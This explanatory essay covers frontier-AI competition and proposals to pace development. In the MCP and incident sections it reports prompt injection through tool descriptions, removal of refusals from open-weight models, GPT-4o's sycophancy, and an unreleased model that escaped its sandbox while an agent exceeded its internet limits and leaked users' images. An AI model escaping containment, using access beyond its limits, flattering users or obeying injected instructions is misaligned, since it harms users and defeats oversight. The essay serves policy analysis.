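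Training on human feedback has lasted partly because developers have changed it. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developer trains the AI to score well by those predictions. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 as part of their work on safety. OpenAI used it in early 2022 to make its language models follow instructions, and rivals copied it because customers liked the result.

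Developers who adopted the method also adopted its weakness, which is that people tend to prefer answers that flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model agreed with users too readily. The company traced part of the problem to training on users' thumbs-up ratings. For mathematics and programming, developers now rely more on automatic checks of whether an answer is right. DeepSeek trained R1 largely this way, but still used predictions of what people prefer in the last stage.

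AI companies have taken up the practice of writing constitutions for their models, but each writes its own. In December 2022 Anthropic described how to train a model to criticise and correct its answers using a list of written principles. OpenAI published its Model Spec in May 2024. Both companies have since given up copyright in their documents, so any rival could adopt either text for free, but the two still differ. OpenAI's ranks whose instructions take priority, while Anthropic's 2026 version explains its reasons at length and leaves more to the model's judgement. Nothing breaks if two companies' models follow different principles, so neither company gains much by adopting the other's. If AI systems do lock in somebody's values, the cause will be something other than the convenience of a shared text.

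### Why rivals adopted the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a set of rules for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools, such as a company's files or a calendar. If ten AI applications each need to use a hundred tools, programmers have to write 1,000 connections without a common standard. With a standard, they need to write only 110, one for each application and each tool. Every new user of the standard saves work for the others, so the protocol has increasing returns, which constitutions lack. *Path Dependence* explains that railway gauges also have increasing returns.

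By December 2025 the Model Context Protocol's software kits had more than 97 million downloads a month, according to the project's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). About 10,000 servers were offering tools through the protocol, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it. The download figure overstates the number of people involved, because automated systems download the same software repeatedly. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* attributes the quick growth partly to the protocol being open from the start.

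The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced on 9 December 2025 that Anthropic had given it the protocol, and that it had also taken over projects from OpenAI and the payments company Block. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, each paid $350,000 for a say in the foundation's direction and budget, The Stack reports. Another 97 members joined in early 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation's board decides how to spend the money and which projects to accept, while the protocol's existing maintainers keep control of the technical work.

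Anthropic's rivals now use its protocol in their products, while its safety policy has had less influence on them. But adopting the protocol posed little risk to these companies, and Anthropic can't use it to make them more careful. It is also too early to say the protocol is locked in, because AI agents can now write much of the code for a new connection, so switching to another standard takes less work than it would have a few years ago.

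The protocol has repeated some of the internet's history. Its first version had no standard way for a remote server to check who was connecting, and its developers added one in March 2025. An attacker can hide instructions in a document or a tool's description and trick an agent into following them. Its developers recommend that a person always be able to refuse an agent's use of a tool, but an application can ignore that advice and still connect.

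### Why safeguards are easier to remove

An application that implements the protocol incorrectly can't connect to its tools, so its developers have an immediate reason to fix the mistake. But a model still works with its safeguards removed, and some users will prefer it that way.

Safeguards are especially easy to remove from open-weight models. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons run on the company's own computers, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any such filter. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo this. In 2024 researchers switched off most refusals in 13 open-weight chat models, without retraining them, by blocking one pattern of internal activity that accompanied refusals. Thousands of altered models are now available on Hugging Face.

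A developer can make a safeguard more durable by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. In August 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Britain's AI Security Institute described training models on data after filtering out material about biological threats. The models still lacked this knowledge after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of such material. However, they could use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The models were also tiny by today's standards, and a rival that wants its model to have the knowledge can skip the filtering.

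The spread of web encryption suggests that a safeguard can also last if it is made a condition of using something people want. Websites could freely go without encryption until Chrome began warning their visitors. Banks, email providers and other services could likewise refuse agents that don't identify their operators or keep a record of their actions. Developers would then lose business by leaving those features out, whether or not they cared about safety. But this wouldn't stop someone from running an altered model on their own machines to plan an attack, since that doesn't require access to those services.

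## Can leaders spend their lead on caution?

Rivals can ignore or remove a leader's safeguards, but the leader has time that they lack. A developer that is months ahead can slow down to work on safety and still be ahead afterward. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both count on this. But if only the leader slows down, it can do so only until its closest rival catches up.

### How much time a lead buys

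Suppose a developer is four months ahead of a rival that advances at the same speed, and then the leader slows to half speed. After eight months, the leader has made four months' worth of progress and the rival has made eight, so they are level. The leader has spent eight months on work that would normally take four, which gives it four extra months for safety.

It gains the same four months whether it slows down a little or stops completely:

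| Leader's speed | Follower draws level after | Leader's progress by then | Extra time for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 4 months | None | 4 months |
| Half speed | 8 months | 4 months' worth | 4 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 16 months | 12 months' worth | 4 months |

If the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of full speed, a follower at full speed catches up after L ÷ (1 − s) months. By then the leader has taken L months longer than it would have needed at full speed to make the same progress, whatever the value of s.

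The leader has more time for caution if the follower depends on copying it. Suppose the leader is four months ahead, and a third of the follower's progress comes from imitation and slows in step with the leader. If the leader drops to half speed, the follower slows to five-sixths of full speed and takes twelve months to catch up. The leader gains six extra months, instead of the four it would gain if the follower didn't rely on copying. If the follower agrees to go at half speed too, the gap never closes and both can stay careful for as long as they like.

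Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. No company has a lead that long. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei estimates the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If they all slowed down together and China did not, they would gain about a year at most, unless their slowdown also slowed China.

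A company can also use its lead only once, so timing matters. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have been wasted because the models of the time were too weak to show how a dangerous AI might behave. He compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can now study such behavior.

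OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried slowing down on their own. According to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI later disclosed that in September it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. That pause followed several incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). In one, an agent found a gap in OpenAI's limits on internet access, reached public chatbot services and leaked users' images. Anthropic's six-week training delay was short, but it is better evidence that a leader will give up time by choice, because it was a precaution. A company that stops after an accident has to fix the problem anyway.

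### Asking for a way to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They also wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao of Meta AI.

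The statement asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, such as ways to check that others are keeping to an agreement, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the researcher Daniel Eth compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off.

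Amodei went further on 12 September, in the essay that proposed pacing the frontier. His plan has three steps, and each depends on different people:

| Step | Who has to act | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's | Each frontier company, by itself if necessary | Anthropic has begun; OpenAI has promised to follow |
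| Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress | Those companies, with legal help from their governments | Anthropic and OpenAI have published proposals, but there is no common limit |
| Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | Governments | The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents |

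Anthropic made a commitment only for itself, and only to the first step. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, much as bank supervisors in some countries work inside the banks they oversee. Without evaluators, no company could tell whether its rivals were keeping a promise to slow down, though having them doesn't by itself slow anything down.

Altman replied within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He promised to admit independent evaluators as well. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, according to Parekh, but Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, did not.

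Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right* that President Trump rejected the idea, saying pacing would hand China an advantage. On 14 September, Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy". He also said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His opposition left the second step without the government support that Amodei had said it would need.

### What the companies have done since

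On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with five principles for a law. Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. An agency could block the training or release of models that crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

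Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would raise the limits as they became more confident in their safeguards. The proposal doesn't say who would enforce the limits or what role government would have. It suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Pachocki admits that different companies' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses much of what a model gains by reasoning at length. A limit that outsiders can't measure would also be easy to break, and 凤凰网 notes that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code.

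Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model applies only to research on making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model immediately. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has estimated how much time such measures would buy. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the group's model gives these median delays:

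| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |

The figures are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but a small number makes sense because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods while they wait, so the delayed training run starts from a better position.

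In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait almost too small to discuss. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first small step, and says it may grow. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown but still sees some value in practising.

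Lifland and Amodei also disagree about what to limit. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on the computing power companies may use for research, because thresholds reward a company for making its models safer. Lifland prefers the cap. Inspectors can count chips, but nobody yet has a reliable way to decide whether a model's safeguards match its abilities. Anthropic's long uncertainty over its biological weapons threshold supports Lifland's position.

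### Who should set the standards?

In the summer of 2026, before the argument over pacing, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each proposed a body to oversee frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares their models:

| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled on | The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | FINRA, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision | The International Atomic Energy Agency |
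| Form | A federal agency | A standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees | An international forum led by the United States |
| Power | Can block a release from the first day | Starts with voluntary reviews before release, which could become a condition of selling | Certifies countries and companies, and uses access to models and markets as leverage |

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes the most detailed proposal. Outside testers would examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only because of these dangers, a limit meant to stop officials from punishing companies they dislike.

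All three proposals dealt mainly with models that companies want to release. But recursive self-improvement takes place inside a company, which could train a model and use it to build the next one without ever releasing it. An aviation-style agency that controlled only releases would not regulate this. Amodei's November principles cover it by letting the government block training and internal use. Parekh thinks this comes close to a licence to train, and calls it the essay's most far-reaching idea.

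Altman's forum depends on American companies being ahead, because a country that can download a model nearly as good as an American one has less reason to accept conditions for access to the American one. Hassabis's body could start soonest because it would be voluntary at first, but a careless company could refuse to join until the reviews became compulsory.

At the G7 summit in June, Hassabis had also called for an American-led standards body. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) replied that governments should accept the proposal only if people from outside the industry help write the standards and somebody enforces them. It points to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Countries that ignore the task force's standards risk being blacklisted, which hurts them in financial markets, so even countries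 outside the G7's authority have a reason to comply.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after calling pacing a conspiracy, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for all AI). The accord is voluntary, and six companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies accepted four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and outside audits, and supervision by their boards.

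Amodei welcomes the accord because it encourages steps like his embedded evaluators, but it isn't an agreement to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor can tell a board whether the company follows its own procedures, but a company can follow them and still go as fast as it likes.

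The White House has considered making the commitments binding. Congress may also act, since Democrats won both houses in November and, according to Parekh, are preparing a comprehensive bill. The bill would need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

### Is slowing down together legal?

American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back what they sell. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to delay their next models by three months, customers could reasonably call them a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

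Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Altman himself has weakened the case for one by saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

Much of what the companies propose doesn't need an antitrust exemption. Each can admit evaluators, publish its own waiting period and hope that others do the same. Sharing methods for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen is very different from fixing prices or release dates. An agreement on how fast to advance is legally harder, but a law that sets the limit for everyone would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. The legal problem is therefore a good reason to pass such a law,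 but only a weak reason to oppose pacing.

### Would the leaders write the rules for themselves?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains enough influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry. All three proposals came from companies the rules would govern. Axios points out that these companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers don't.

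The leading companies also have commercial reasons to want rules. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American companies are warning about danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models take business from them.

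Amodei answers that his rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier. He also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed, and says that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. An Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October makes this less reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than no bill.

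Whether pacing protects the leaders depends on the kind of limit. If every developer has to halve its speed, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Amodei presents this as an attraction, since coordinated pacing would allow more time while the leading companies kept their commercial advantage and the United States kept its lead. A ceiling on capability lets followers catch up, because the leader has to stop when it reaches the ceiling. A waiting period that covers only models with significantly greater capabilities also mostly slows whoever is ahead. The regulatory capture objection therefore applies much more to expensive certification and uniform speed limits than to ceilings and waiting periods.

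A company can have an interest in a good rule, but that interest means someone else should choose the thresholds and do the testing, as Brookings asks.

### Developers outside the agreement

An American agreement wouldn't bind Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. In early December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American one, by Raschka's measure. If American companies held back a dangerous ability for much longer than that, it might first reach the public in a Chinese model that anyone can download for free, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

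Some writers think this fear is exaggerated. *America First* asks whether the United States could set the pace of AI alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China as a practical follower that is short of computing power, accepts a lag of one or two years in its models, and tries to win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons sooner. If that is right, some American caution about models would change little. But the measured gap is now months, which leaves much less room for caution. The better reason to think the United States could slow down alone is that Chinese developers learn from American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat too, though nobody knows by how much.

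Amodei wants to pair pacing with tighter export controls on chips, which would slow China without its consent. Lifland doubts that this could buy enough time. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so it will require an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

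China has safety rules of its own. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register with the government and undergo a security assessment if their service could sway public opinion. These rules are largely about political control of what models say. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, and that September a non-binding safety framework drawn up under China's internet regulator listed loss of human control among the dangers. China's government can delay a product at home, but none of these measures limits how quickly a developer may improve its models.

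Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improvement harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Satellites could count missile silos, but they couldn't detect a company breaking a waiting period by letting a new model work on its successor for a few days, on the same chips that serve its customers. Evaluators would have to work inside both Chinese and American companies to catch that.
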